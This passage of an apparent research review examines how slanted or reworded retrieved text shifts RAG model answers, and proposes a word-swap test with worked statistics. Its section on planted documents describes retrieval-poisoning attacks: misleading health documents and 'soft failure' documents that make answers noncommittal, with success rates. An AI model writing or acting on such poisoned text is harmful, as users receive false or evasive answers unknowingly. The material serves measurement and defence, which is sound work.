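There were two types of prompt, regular and enhanced. With retrieval, the regular prompt contained the question, the retrieved passages and an instruction to use nothing else. The enhanced prompt also named and described the slant, listed its typical vocabulary and included an instruction to write an answer that reflected the slant.

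To measure the carry-over, the researchers calculated how similar the answers were in meaning to the typical articles, with 1 as the highest possible score. The table shows the averages for the four models. The example word pairs come from a July follow-up, Salari, Amamou and colleagues (2026), *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*

| Pole | Example word pair | Regular prompt, without → with retrieval | Enhanced prompt, without → with retrieval |
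|---|---|---|---|
| 1+: disputed drugs as effective treatments | mechanical, ventilation | 0.80 → 0.87 | 0.76 → 0.86 |
| 1−: mental health in the pandemic | anxiety, depression | 0.73 → 0.83 | 0.74 → 0.85 |
| 2+: research ethics | translation, omissions | 0.78 → 0.78 | 0.62 → 0.74 |
| 2−: comparisons that favour disputed drugs | hydroxychloroquine, azithromycin | 0.78 → 0.84 | 0.74 → 0.87 |
| 3+: statistics that favour disputed drugs | adjusted, mortality | 0.80 → 0.88 | 0.78 → 0.89 |
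| 3−: data sharing and discussion | online, supplementary | 0.75 → 0.76 | 0.75 → 0.80 |

With retrieval, the answers became more similar to the articles for nearly every pole. A separate measure of shared vocabulary showed much the same pattern. For the first pole with the regular prompt, it rose from 0.66 to 0.72.

Salari and colleagues conclude that the enhanced prompt strengthens the carry-over. Averaged over the six poles, retrieval added about 0.05 with the regular prompt and 0.10 with the enhanced one. But most of that difference comes from the enhanced prompt's lower scores without retrieval. With retrieval, the averages were almost the same, at 0.83 and 0.84. The paper's text and its table of significance tests also differ on which result is not statistically significant.

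Some of the "ideology" may reflect where an article appeared more than its views. The research-ethics pole includes pairs such as "translation" with "omissions" and "reliability" with "warrant", which look like a publisher's disclaimer about translated material.

The larger problem for this topic is that the articles differ in their claims as well as their wording. Some say that hydroxychloroquine saves lives, and a model told to use only those articles should report that claim. Its answer would become more similar to the articles even if their connotations had no effect. To isolate the effect of wording, the researchers would need articles that report the same findings in different words.

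In one example, the enhanced prompt changed Gemini's answer without any retrieved text. The answer to the regular prompt was that hydroxychloroquine with azithromycin was not an effective treatment, while the answer to the enhanced prompt was that the combination had shown promise. The enhanced prompt instructed the model to adopt a slant, which is a much stronger influence than a word in a passage.

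### Does temperature matter?

The follow-up repeated the experiment at five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. Temperature, $T$, divides every logit before the model converts the logits to probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

In the earlier example, "comparing" had a logit of 5.0 and "testing" had 4.0. At a temperature of 0.9, "comparing" is about 3 times as likely as "testing". At 0.5 it is about 7 times as likely, and at 0.1 about 22,000 times. So at a low temperature, a prime rarely affects which token is chosen unless it changes which token has the highest logit. At a higher temperature, a smaller change in the logits can also affect some of the answers.

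The results are consistent with this, but the effect was tiny. With retrieval and the enhanced prompt, average similarity of meaning rose from 0.826 at a temperature of 0.1 to 0.835 at 0.5, then stayed about the same. Retrieval made more than ten times as much difference. With the regular prompt, similarity was highest at 0.9. Lowering the temperature would therefore do very little to keep a slant in the retrieved text out of the answer.

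Salari and colleagues also report that, without retrieval, similarity under the regular prompt rose sharply at temperature 0.3 and then fell. This looks more like a mistake in the data than a real effect. Qwen2.5's similarity to the articles promoting disputed drugs was 0.90 at that temperature, almost identical to its score with retrieval, and 0.80–0.82 at the other four temperatures. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini show the same pattern.

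### Spin in medical abstracts

Medical abstracts come closer to a test of wording, because authors can describe the same results more or less favourably. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) defines spin as a distorted presentation of results that misleads readers about how well a treatment works. It cites audits that found spin in 47–71% of abstracts for trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, depending on the field.

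Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, tested how spin affects language models. They used 30 abstracts of cancer trials from an earlier study of human readers. The trials had found no statistically significant benefit on their main outcomes, but the abstracts all overstated the treatment's value. The earlier researchers had written a neutral version of each abstract, within 25 words of the original's length, and replaced the treatments' names with labels such as "treatment A".

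Yun and colleagues gave both versions to 22 models and asked, among other things, how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, on a scale from 0 to 10. For each model, they estimated

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{spin}$$

where spin is 1 for the original abstract and 0 for the neutral one. $\beta_1$ is then the average difference between the two versions.

The models rated the treatment 3.38 points higher on average when the abstract contained spin. For the human experts in the earlier study, the difference was 0.71. Every model had a larger difference than the experts, including the models that specialise in medicine. (All 22 models date from 2024 or earlier.)

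However, the two versions don't always report the same results. In one pair, both do give the same figures for how long patients went before their cancer progressed. The original says treatment A "was as effective as" the alternative, and the neutral version says it "was not more effective". The change is almost purely one of wording, although failing to find a difference doesn't show that two treatments are equally good.

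But the neutral version also adds death rates, which were slightly higher with treatment A, and leaves out how long responses lasted, which was a median of 19.0 months with treatment A and 10.8 months with the alternative. A reader could reasonably give the original a higher score because of these differences alone.

The two versions in another pair differ even more. The original reports that a screening method found more true cases in women with mildly abnormal test results (14.4% compared with 11.4%). The neutral version gives the figures for all the women, among whom the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. GPT-4o mini scored the benefit at 7 for the original and 3 for the neutral version, but the two versions contained different evidence.

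Experts read the same pairs and their ratings changed much less, so the models were probably too easily swayed. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the 3.38 points came from favourable language and how much from the choice of results. Models may also simply use more of the scale than people do.

Most of the models could recognise spin to some extent when asked directly. Average accuracy was 67% (guessing would give 50%), and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97%. Yet spin swayed even models with over 80% accuracy more than it swayed the experts. Similarly, in the idiom experiments, some models could identify a scene correctly but fail to use it when interpreting the expression. When Yun and colleagues asked the models to look for spin before rating the treatment, the difference fell from 3.38 to 1.14, so the models could make some use of this ability.

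In the part of the study most like RAG, the models rewrote the abstracts for a general reader. Three models then rated the treatment's benefit from these summaries alone, and scored it 2.47, 3.59 and 4.32 points higher when the summary came from an abstract with spin. So the slant carried over into newly written text, which a rating on a scale can't show. However, the raters were themselves susceptible to spin, and no people rated the summaries.

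Yun and colleagues repeated the experiment with 150 abstracts on orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity. This time GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions, and the average difference in ratings was 1.99. They suggest the effect was smaller because a model did the rewriting. If GPT-4o removed less of the spin than a person would, the two versions would have been more alike.

### One false claim, 19 wordings

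A cleaner way to test wording is to keep the claim fixed. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (July 2026), Du, Wastl and colleagues took 3,462 facts, replaced the right answer in each with a wrong one, such as London for the capital of France, and expressed each false claim in 19 ways. The wordings varied in form (such as a statement, a command or a question), evidentiality (where the information comes from), epistemic stance (how certain the speaker is) and tone.

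After each statement, they asked the model separately whether Paris was the capital of France and whether London was. A model followed the context if it said no to Paris and yes to London, and stuck to its own knowledge if it said the opposite. The context-following rate is

$$\text{CFR} = \frac{C}{C + M}$$

where $C$ is the number of times the model followed the context and $M$ is the number of times it relied on what it had learned in training. If a model follows 30 statements, rejects 50 and gives inconsistent answers to 20, its rate is $30/80$, or 37.5%. Du and colleagues counted only facts that the model got right without the statement.

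They ranked the wordings for each of 16 Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, then averaged the ranks. Ten of the 19 wordings ranked significantly higher or lower than chance. The last column below is a judgement about whether each wording really makes the same claim:

| Wording | Example | Models followed it | Same claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child-directed | "Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London" | More | Yes |
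| Formal | "The sovereign capital of the French Republic is London" | More | Yes |
| Emotional | "Just accept the goddamn truth that London is the capital of France!" | More | Yes |
| Command | "Remember that London is the capital of France" | More | Yes |
| Authority | "According to the World Factbook, the capital of France is London" | More | Yes, with a source |
| Supposition | "Suppose London is the capital of France" | More | No, it asks the model to imagine it |
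| Question | "Isn't London the capital of France?" | Less | Partly |
| Someone's belief | "My brother believes the capital of France is London" | Less | No |
| Uncertain | "The capital of France might be London" | Less | No, it is weaker |
| Counterfactual | "If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France" | Less | No |

Much of this behavior is reasonable. The wordings that models followed less often express less commitment to the claim, so a person would also give them less weight. Citing the World Factbook gives a reason to believe a claim, and "suppose" is a request to accept one for the sake of argument.

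The effect of tone is the best evidence that wording has an effect of its own. Speaking to the model as if it were a child adds no evidence that London is the capital of France, and neither does calling France "the French Republic", so if such changes make a passage more persuasive, the wording is responsible. Average ranks show which wordings were more persuasive, but not by how much.

Larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models followed the false statements less often. Instruction tuning usually had the same effect, though the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3 8B followed them 18.1% more than its base version. In some model families, the differences between groups of wordings grew with model size. A larger model might therefore follow false claims less often overall but be more sensitive to their wording.

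Models were more likely to follow a claim when it was worded formally or cited an authority. Manuals, official guidance and academic papers are formal and often cite authorities, so models may be more likely to follow the documents that organisations put into RAG systems, whether or not they are right. But this experiment used single sentences instead of retrieved passages, and its yes-or-no questions couldn't show a change in framing. It also didn't test wording meant to make a model take a term in the wrong sense.

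Small changes in wording can also affect whether a model reports someone's belief correctly. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026) tested 18 phrases on 10 models, which had to confirm what a speaker had just said they believed. Accuracy was generally higher when the belief was true, although its truth shouldn't matter. The gap was 28 percentage points for "believe", 49 for "am certain" and 50 for "vaguely remember". For "seriously doubt", it was reversed, at −14.

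The study also varied how confident the speaker was. For the five largest models, accuracy was at least 73% at every confidence level from 0% to 80%. At 100%, accuracy fell by 18–48% for false beliefs, depending on the model, and hardly changed for true ones. Perhaps the speaker's complete certainty made the models more likely to correct the speaker instead of reporting the belief. In a RAG system, the same tendency could distort an answer about what a document's author thinks.

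### Repetition, order and written reasoning

Search results often contain several versions of the same argument. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) examines how this affects answers. It uses GroupQA, a set of 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power is renewable. Each question comes with about nine documents from web searches (15,058 in total), including at least one on each side.

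In the main experiment, all the documents opposed the model's original answer. They were either different documents or paraphrases of a single one, and the model received up to ten of them. The table shows how often the model changed its answer, and how many documents it needed on average when it did:

| Model | Changed with different documents | Changed with paraphrases | Documents needed, different / paraphrased |
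|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 / 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 / 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 / 1.67 |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 / 1.95 |

Paraphrases changed more answers than different documents did in every model, although they add no new evidence. For Llama 3.1 70B, different documents were more persuasive when there were only one or two, but paraphrases became more persuasive as the number grew. Naphade compares this to the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as more truthful after hearing it repeatedly.

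Part of the difference might come from the quality of the text. The different documents were paragraphs from web pages, and some were barely relevant. One of the "documents" against the diamond industry is just an entry from a list of references. A model wrote the paraphrases, which may have been clearer.

In this experiment the wording changes but the claim stays the same, so the extra persuasion comes from repeating the claim, not from the associations of one particular word. Repetition could still make priming worse, because RAG systems often split documents into overlapping chunks and may retrieve the same sentence twice. If "cross-validation" appears in four chunks, the reader model has four chances to copy it. But nobody has tested whether repetition also strengthens a term's default sense, and in *When More Becomes Less*, repeating a word had little effect on its synonyms.

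When Naphade gave the models one document on each side, they were less likely to change their answer if the document that agreed with it came first. For Llama 3.1 70B, this order raised the probability of keeping the original answer by 3.5%. Repetition had less influence when there was evidence on both sides, though paraphrases still influenced some of the smaller models more than repetition did.

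Asking the models to reason step by step didn't correct any of this, and changed the average probability of "yes" by less than half a percentage point. However, the request came after the model had already answered, which probably made it more likely to justify that answer. This is therefore weak evidence about models that reason before they answer, as the strongest current models do.

The models' explanations were also unreliable. Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B which document would change its decision most if removed, then removed each document in turn to check. The model was right for 26% of the questions, compared with about 11% for guessing among nine documents, so you can't reliably find the source of a slant by asking the model.

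### Documents planted to mislead

Some people have reason to choose wording that sways a model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* considers an attacker who adds misleading health documents to the collection a RAG system searches. The experiments treat the document as already retrieved, so they test only the reader model.

The study used 22 questions about COVID-19 treatments and 27 about other treatments, each with a known answer. These are the percentages of answers that agreed with the medical evidence when the user asked a neutral question and the prompt contained at most one document:

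| Document | COVID-19, GPT-4.1 | COVID-19, GPT-5 | Other health, GPT-4.1 | Other health, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 86.3 | 88.9 | 81.6 |
| Helpful | 95.3 | 94.8 | 98.2 | 98.7 |
| Harmful, written by people | 70.3 | 80.2 | 37.7 | 43.4 |
| Harmful, paraphrased by a model | 83.4 | 85.5 | 62.9 | 57.7 |
| Most misleading type written by a model | 19.2 | 31.1 | 4.4 | 2.6 |

A single misleading document could lower GPT-5's accuracy from 81.6% to 2.6%. The models resisted misinformation about COVID-19 better, perhaps because developers had focused on it more in training. In the study, models also stayed much more accurate when the prompt included helpful evidence alongside the misleading documents.

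Paraphrased documents did less damage than the originals, but the difference may not be due to wording because the two sets aren't matched. There were 296 originals and 422 paraphrases, spread differently over the questions, and the paraphrasing may have changed some of the claims. The researchers attribute the effect of the most misleading type of document partly to its fluent, confident writing. Those documents also make false medical claims, so the experiment can't separate the effect of style from that of content.

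The clearest effect of wording in this study came from the user's question. Given the same harmful documents about other treatments, GPT-4.1 was right 50.9% of the time when the question leaned towards the correct answer and 32.6% when it leaned the other way. For a smaller DeepSeek model, the figures were 53.1% and 22.9%. Some of these questions go beyond wording by saying that the user's doctor recommended the treatment, which a model could treat as evidence.

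A planted document can also make an answer useless without making it false. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested documents designed to produce fluent but noncommittal answers. Asked about the origin of the song "Hotel California", for example, a model might discuss the song at length but say that accounts of its origin conflict. They call this a soft failure. Users may not notice the attack, because the answer seems to reflect a gap in the sources.

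The attacker can add one document for each target question and see the system's answers, but has no access to the model's internals. This setup is most realistic for systems that search the open web or pages that anyone can edit. The main tests used only questions the system could answer correctly before the attack, up to 100 from each of three datasets.

With one of the two search models tested, the attack caused soft failures in 80–98% of cases, depending on the dataset and the reader model, while outright refusals stayed below 15%. Retrieving more passages didn't weaken the attack, which still succeeded more than 92% of the time on one dataset when the reader model received ten passages. A filter for unnatural text also helped little, and on financial questions the planted documents looked more natural than the genuine ones.

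The three main reader models were Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, all small and old, so these rates may not apply to current systems. The result still matters for priming because it concerns an answer's emphasis. The model may mention the right facts but present a settled question as disputed.

### Could an attack work through connotation alone?

Each of these attacks uses false claims or repetition, not just word associations. The misleading health documents make false claims, and the soft-failure documents misrepresent the evidence by inventing doubt. An attacker who exploited the effect of paraphrases would be using repetition. These experiments therefore can't show whether a document could mislead a model if every statement in it were true and appeared only once.

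The results on tone suggest that an attack through connotation alone might have some effect, since formal or emotional wording made models more likely to accept a claim. But the claim in that study was false, and the study doesn't report how much each tone increased acceptance. An attacker who can plant a document would probably influence the answer much more with a false claim. Connotation would be harder to detect, though, because a fact-check of the document would find no errors.

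Accurate but slanted wording is more likely to come from ordinary authors. For example, researchers may describe a disappointing trial in hopeful terms without intending to manipulate a RAG system, and the figures in their abstracts may all be correct.

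## How can the effect be measured?

The word-swap test measures how much one word changes an answer. It compares the model's answers when it is given each of two passages that state the same facts but differ in that word. Most of the experiments on slanted text lacked such pairs. Anyone who can edit a RAG system's prompt can run the test, since it doesn't require access to the model's internals. The hard parts are writing a fair pair of passages and deciding what counts as a change of framing.

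### The word-swap test

1. Choose the suspect term and write down the framing it might cause. For the interview passage, the term is "cross-validation", and the suspected framing is that the researchers tested their results on data (the "testing frame"). Do this before reading any answers, because it is easy to find a suspicious word near a bad answer afterwards.
2. Write a version of the passage that replaces the term and keeps the facts. "Cross-validation against the sites' incident records" becomes "cross-checking against the sites' incident records".
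3. Write another version that keeps the term and makes a harmless change of the same size, such as "reinforced" for "strengthened". This neutral swap shows how much any edit changes the answers.
4. Keep the question, the instructions, the model's settings, the other passages and their order the same. Edit the passage after the search step, because editing the stored document could change which passages the search retrieves.
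5. Collect several answers to each version, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.
6. Label each answer's framing, and label separately whether its facts are right. The people or models doing this shouldn't know which version produced the answer.
7. Repeat this for many questions, each with its own passage. Two hundred questions about one passage would mostly measure that passage.

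*RAG-Stress* provides a template for the fourth step. It changes a single assertion between the original and edited passages and keeps the documents in a fixed order. It also places the answer near the beginning, middle or end of the text, and tests each position with both a strict and a soft instruction. A word-swap test could vary the position of the term in the same way. But *RAG-Stress* edits the facts, so its pairs measure how far a model follows evidence, not how it responds to wording.

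Software can write the neutral swaps. In *AgentDiff* (2026), a small model replaces two or three common verbs or adjectives and leaves technical terms alone. A larger model then accepts the new version if a correct solution would still give the same answer. A person should write the main swap, because it has to replace a technical term. A model that interprets "cross-validation" in the statistical sense might also reject "cross-checking" as a different claim, even though the two terms mean the same thing in the passage.

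The replacement term also has associations. "Triangulation", for example, suits qualitative research but is also a surveying method. Researchers can guard against this problem by using two or three replacements, because an effect that appears with only one may come from that replacement rather than the original term.

Framing and correctness need separate labels because an answer can get one right and the other wrong:

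| Answer about the interview study | Framing | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| They compared the interviews with incident records, and a second coder classified the transcripts independently. | Comparing sources | Right |
| They tested the findings on held-out data. | Testing | Wrong |
| They used the incident records as a test set for the findings. | Testing | Partly right |
| They compared the interviews with payroll records. | Comparing sources | Wrong |
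| They used cross-validation. | Unclear | Right but incomplete |

The last answer shows why the labels need an "unclear" option. It repeats the passage's term without indicating which sense the model gave it.

### Why the test needs a neutral swap

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show in *Compared to What?* that without a neutral swap for comparison, a model's sensitivity to rewording can look like gender bias. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence, it changed 14.1%, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant.

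The size of the edit also matters. When paraphrases changed 5% of the tokens in a patient's description, Llama 3.1 8B changed 6% of its answers about whether the patient could manage at home, compared with 14% when paraphrases changed 60% of the tokens. A one-word swap should therefore be compared with a neutral one-word swap, because a heavily rewritten passage would make the baseline rate of changed answers too high.

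Asking the same question repeatedly is not a substitute for comparing an edit with paraphrases. Yang and colleagues tested four kinds of edit on three medical decisions with two Llama models, for 24 combinations. In 14 of them, the edit changed the answers more than repeated sampling did, but only two of those effects were still significant when compared with paraphrases.

The comparison can still detect some real effects. When Yang and colleagues swapped the gender in a description and asked whether the patient was male, the 8-billion-parameter model changed 87% of its answers. They also found a small gender bias when Qwen3 32B classified biographies as describing a professor or a nurse. Making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. But gender swaps changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did, because the log-odds were usually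 too far from zero for a shift of 0.5 to reverse the answer.

If the model's logits are available, a word-swap test can detect small shifts like this one. Give the model the same opening for every answer, such as "The researchers ensured reliability by", and calculate

$$\Delta = (z_{\text{testing}} - z_{\text{comparing}})_{\text{with term}} - (z_{\text{testing}} - z_{\text{comparing}})_{\text{without term}}$$

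In the made-up logits used earlier, the prime raised the difference between "testing" and "comparing" from −1 to 0.5, so $\Delta = 1.5$. Measuring this shift is far more sensitive than counting changed answers, but it covers only one token of the answer. Logits are also unavailable for many commercial models.

A neutral swap is never perfectly neutral. Yang and colleagues point out that a paraphrase of a medical case can shift its emphasis. If a neutral swap changes the meaning, it will change more answers than it should and make the suspect term look less influential by comparison. After a null result, the term may still have an effect that the test couldn't distinguish from that of an ordinary edit.

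### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a test has 200 questions, each about a different passage that uses "cross-validation" for comparing sources. The model answers each question once with the term in the passage and once with "cross-checking" in its place. The testing frame appears in 46 answers with the term and 18 without it:

| | Testing frame without the term | Other framing without the term | Total |
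|---|---|---|---|
| Testing frame with the term | 12 | 34 | 46 |
| Other framing with the term | 6 | 148 | 154 |
| Total | 18 | 182 | 200 |

The effect is the difference between the two rates:

$$\frac{46}{200} - \frac{18}{200} = 23\% - 9\% = 14 \text{ percentage points}$$

McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain a difference like this. It ignores the 160 pairs in which both answers have the same label and looks only at the 40 that changed. If the term made no difference, each of those 40 pairs would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. In fact, 34 have the testing frame only with the term and 6 only without it. With $b$ and $c$ for these two counts, the test statistic is

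$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(34-6)^2}{34+6} = \frac{784}{40} = 19.6$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. The exact version of the test calculates the chance that 40 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 34 to 6, which is about 0.000008. *Instability Floors* (2026) explains that this version is valid with a single answer per version of the text if the cases are independent. The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about 8 to 20 points, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its existence.

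Suppose the testing frame appears in 46 answers with the original passage and 42 after the neutral swap, with 13 pairs losing the frame and 9 gaining it. The effect of the neutral swap is $(46-42)/200$, or 2 percentage points, so $14 - 2 = 12$ points are attributable to the term.

The original passage cancels out of this subtraction:

$$(46 - 18) - (46 - 42) = 42 - 18 = 24$$

The 12 points are the difference between the neutral version, which contains the term, and the version without it. McNemar's test can compare the two. If 32 pairs have the testing frame only in the neutral version and 8 only in the version without the term, $\chi^2 = 24^2/40 = 14.4$, and the exact p-value is about 0.0002.

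The main swap changed the framing label, in either direction, in 40 of 200 pairs (20%), and the neutral swap did so in 22 (11%). A harmless edit therefore produced more than half as many changes as removing the term did. The 14-point effect doesn't show this because changes in opposite directions cancel out, so the neutral swap contributes only 2 points to it.

A test of this size would miss small effects. With 40 changed pairs, the split would have to be at least 27 to 13, an effect of 7 percentage points, to be significant at the 5% level. Detecting a term that misled the model in 3% of answers would require a much larger test.

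*Instability Floors* also notes that measuring the effect for a single passage requires several answers to each version. If the testing frame appears in 7 of 10 answers with the term and 2 of 10 without it, the estimated effect for that passage is 50 percentage points, although ten answers is a small sample. The overall estimate is the average effect over the 200 passages, and its uncertainty is calculated from how much the effect varies between passages. Treating the ten answers per version as 2,000 independent pairs would understate that uncertainty.

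Extra versions of the text can help show why a term has an effect. One could define the term, and another could keep the term but replace "coder", "classify" and "labels". If replacing these words removes the testing frame, their associations contributed to it.

### Adapting Leak-Rate

Labelling thousands of answers by hand takes a long time. Leak-Rate, which Gonen and colleagues developed to measure the effect of unrelated words in short prompts, is a rough automatic alternative. For retrieved text, the test output is the answer generated from the passage with the term, and the control is the answer generated from the passage without it. An embedding model then calculates which answer in each pair is closer in meaning to a short description of the unwanted sense, such as "testing a predictive model on held-out data".

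Suppose the answer with the term is closer in 110 pairs, the other answer is closer in 60, and 30 pairs tie. Then

$$\text{Leak-Rate} = \frac{110 + 0.5 \times 30}{200} = 62.5\%$$

The neutral swap needs its own score, with the answer to the neutral version as the control. If that score is 52%, the term raised the rate by 10.5 points more than an ordinary edit would.

The description has to represent the unwanted sense rather than the term. If the embedding model compared the answers with the word "cross-validation", a correct answer that repeated the passage's term would count as leakage. Removing both "cross-validation" and "cross-checking" from the answers before the comparison reduces this problem further. Gonen and colleagues also cut off each output after the first full stop. That suits a prompt about someone's favourite food, but the framing of a RAG answer may not be clear until the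 second or third sentence.

Even with these changes, the score only measures how closely an answer resembles the unwanted sense. The answer "the researchers did not use held-out data" would probably score as close, though its framing is correct. Leak-Rate is therefore most useful for choosing which terms to test properly.

### What existing RAG measures capture

Researchers have developed several measures of how retrieved text misleads a model. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measure how strongly an irrelevant passage tempts a model to answer. They give the model a question $q$ and a passage $p$ that doesn't contain the answer, and tell it to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The distracting effect is the probability that it fails to do so:

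$$DE_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

A passage with a score above 0.8 counts as a hard distractor, and one below 0.2 as a weak distractor. To check that the score matters in practice, Amiraz and colleagues added a distractor to a prompt that already contained a passage with the answer. For four of the seven models, the table shows the percentage of right answers with the useful passage alone, and how many percentage points each kind of distractor took off:

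| Model | Right with useful passage only | Points lost, weak distractor | Points lost, hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 84.1 | 2.6 | 10.8 |

A hard distractor lowered accuracy by about 6 to 11 points across all seven models. The same passages tended to distract different models, with rank correlations between 0.47 and 0.76. Although a reranker improves search, the irrelevant passages it placed near the top were more distracting than those near the top without one.

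One of their examples comes close to priming. The question was which film featured the song "On the Road Again", and the correct answer, *Honeysuckle Rose*, was in the useful passage. The distractor explicitly described it as a common misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon 3 3B still answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*.

However, the distracting effect can't measure priming by a useful passage. The interview passage contains the answer, so a good model should answer the question and score near 1. The score also doesn't depend on the content of the answer.

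Another problem is that extra excerpts make a prompt both longer and more confusing. To separate these effects, Repantis and colleagues introduced a matched control in May 2026. It replaces 15 of the 19 competing excerpts with low-ranked ones of the same length, so any improvement must come from the excerpts' content.

For Phi-2, this raised exact-match accuracy by 6 points (95% confidence interval 1 to 11), about a fifth of the drop caused by the 19 competitors. The remaining loss isn't all due to length, since four strong competitors stayed in the prompt and the low-ranked excerpts may have competed too. For both models, the improvement was clearer in how often the output contained the right answer anywhere, which rose by 7 points for Phi-2 and 9 for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

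A word-swap test applies the same principle to a single word. If the suspect word appears in several retrieved passages, the matched control is still useful alongside this test, because removing those passages would also shorten the prompt.

Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, examine how models use evidence at each step of an answer. They split 1,500 medical questions into 11,007 smaller questions, called facets, and retrieved passages for each. Three models then answered every facet from the passages alone, from the passages and their own knowledge, and from their own knowledge alone. To score whether a passage $c$ supports an answer $a$, a separate language model estimates the probability that the passage implies the answer and subtracts the probability that it contradicts it:

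$$\text{faith}(a, c) = P(\text{entail}) - P(\text{contradict})$$

Comparing the three kinds of answer gives five categories. For 38.1% of the facets, retrieval corrected a wrong answer. For another 28.4%, the researchers concluded that the model had relevant evidence but ignored it and relied on its training instead. Retrieval found nothing relevant for only 7.0%. The share of facets with ignored evidence ranged from 12.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 38.2% for Llama 3 8B, and was 42.3% overall on a set of general-knowledge questions.

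The 28.4% probably includes cases in which there was little evidence to ignore. A facet counts as ignored evidence when the model fails to answer from the passages alone but succeeds with its own knowledge. One facet asked whether Billy Vessels won the Heisman Trophy, an American football award. The model declined to answer from the passages alone but answered yes when it used its own knowledge. Elchafei and colleagues count this as ignored evidence, but they also describe the evidence as insufficient to fully support the answer, in which case the model was right to decline.

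Facets could still help to diagnose priming. Asking "What did the researchers compare the interviews with?" and "Did they test a predictive model?" would reveal more than the general question about reliability. But a primed answer can still be consistent with the evidence. "The researchers used cross-validation" follows directly from the passage, so it would get a high support score however the model interpreted "cross-validation".

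### Why a supported answer can still mislead

Many RAG systems check their answers with a faithfulness score, which is the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved text supports. Consider this constructed answer about the interview study:

> The researchers strengthened their findings with cross-validation. A second coder also classified the transcripts without seeing the first coder's labels.

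The passage supports both claims, so the faithfulness score is $2/2$, or 100%. But the answer doesn't mention the incident records, and only that mention showed what "cross-validation" meant. A reader who knows the term from statistics will think the researchers tested a classifier.

Checks of this kind often deliberately exclude framing. *Averaging Bias* (2026) includes a prompt for a model that judges summaries one sentence at a time. The prompt allows changes of style, with the instruction that "only factual content matters". This rule is sensible for catching invented facts, but it means that the model does not assess what the whole summary emphasises or leaves out.

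*JANUS* (2026) draws on older research into how people mislead each other with true statements by choosing which facts to mention and what to stress. A model can also mislead in this way without intending to.

A more detailed scale catches some of these errors. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) uses five levels to score how well each cited sentence represents its source, instead of only marking it as supported or unsupported. The intermediate levels cover claims that have lost an important qualifier or gained a context that changes their meaning. The constructed answer would lose points on such a scale because it omits an important qualifier, "against the sites' incident records".

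Kim and Kim measured the gap between faithfulness and framing in *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (October 2026). Models answered 1,024 questions that each asked for one kind of explanation, such as the economic causes of Rome's fall. The textbooks behind the questions offered about five valid lines of explanation per question, and about two of them matched the request. Perspective precision is the share of an answer's explanations that are the kind the user asked for.

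Without documents, GPT-5 had a faithfulness score of 35.0% and a perspective precision of 39.6%. When the prompt contained exactly the right documents, faithfulness nearly doubled to 67.5%, but precision rose only to 48.8%. An answer that gave every valid explanation would have a precision of 41.4%. The documents therefore made the answers much better supported but only slightly better focused. Scores for relevance to the question did not help distinguish the wanted explanations from the unwanted ones, because both were about equally close to the question in meaning.

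Kim and Kim's experiment shows that a RAG system can improve on the standard measure while its framing hardly changes. It doesn't measure priming directly, because they didn't test whether particular words caused the models to include explanations that the user hadn't asked for.

### Labels and questions that change the result

Parts of the prompt that have nothing to do with the suspect term can change answers by as much as the term does. RAG software often puts a label such as "Reference:" before each passage. In June 2026, Zhu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, tested whether such labels matter. They took 500 multiple-choice questions, added a statement that a wrong option was correct, and changed only the label before the statement. These are the percentages of GPT-5.5's answers that adopted the wrong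 option:

| Label | Direct statement | Statement inside a short passage |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction: | 95.6 | 39.2 |
| Reference: | 80.2 | 39.4 |
| None | 72.4 | 29.8 |
| Example: | 11.4 | 23.2 |

The range for direct statements is enormous, but the passages are closer to RAG. There, the gap between "Reference:" and "Example:" was about 16 points, slightly more than the whole 14-point effect in the worked example. If the two versions of a passage had different labels, the labels alone could produce a result of that size. Zhu and colleagues recommend that studies report the exact text around each passage. (A made-up label, "Zorple:", had the highest rate of all for Llama 3 8B, at 88.4%, so it isn't safe to assume that a meaningless label is neutral.)

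The effect almost disappeared on arithmetic problems, where the model could work out the answer itself. The same may be true of priming, so a test should use the kinds of questions people ask the system.

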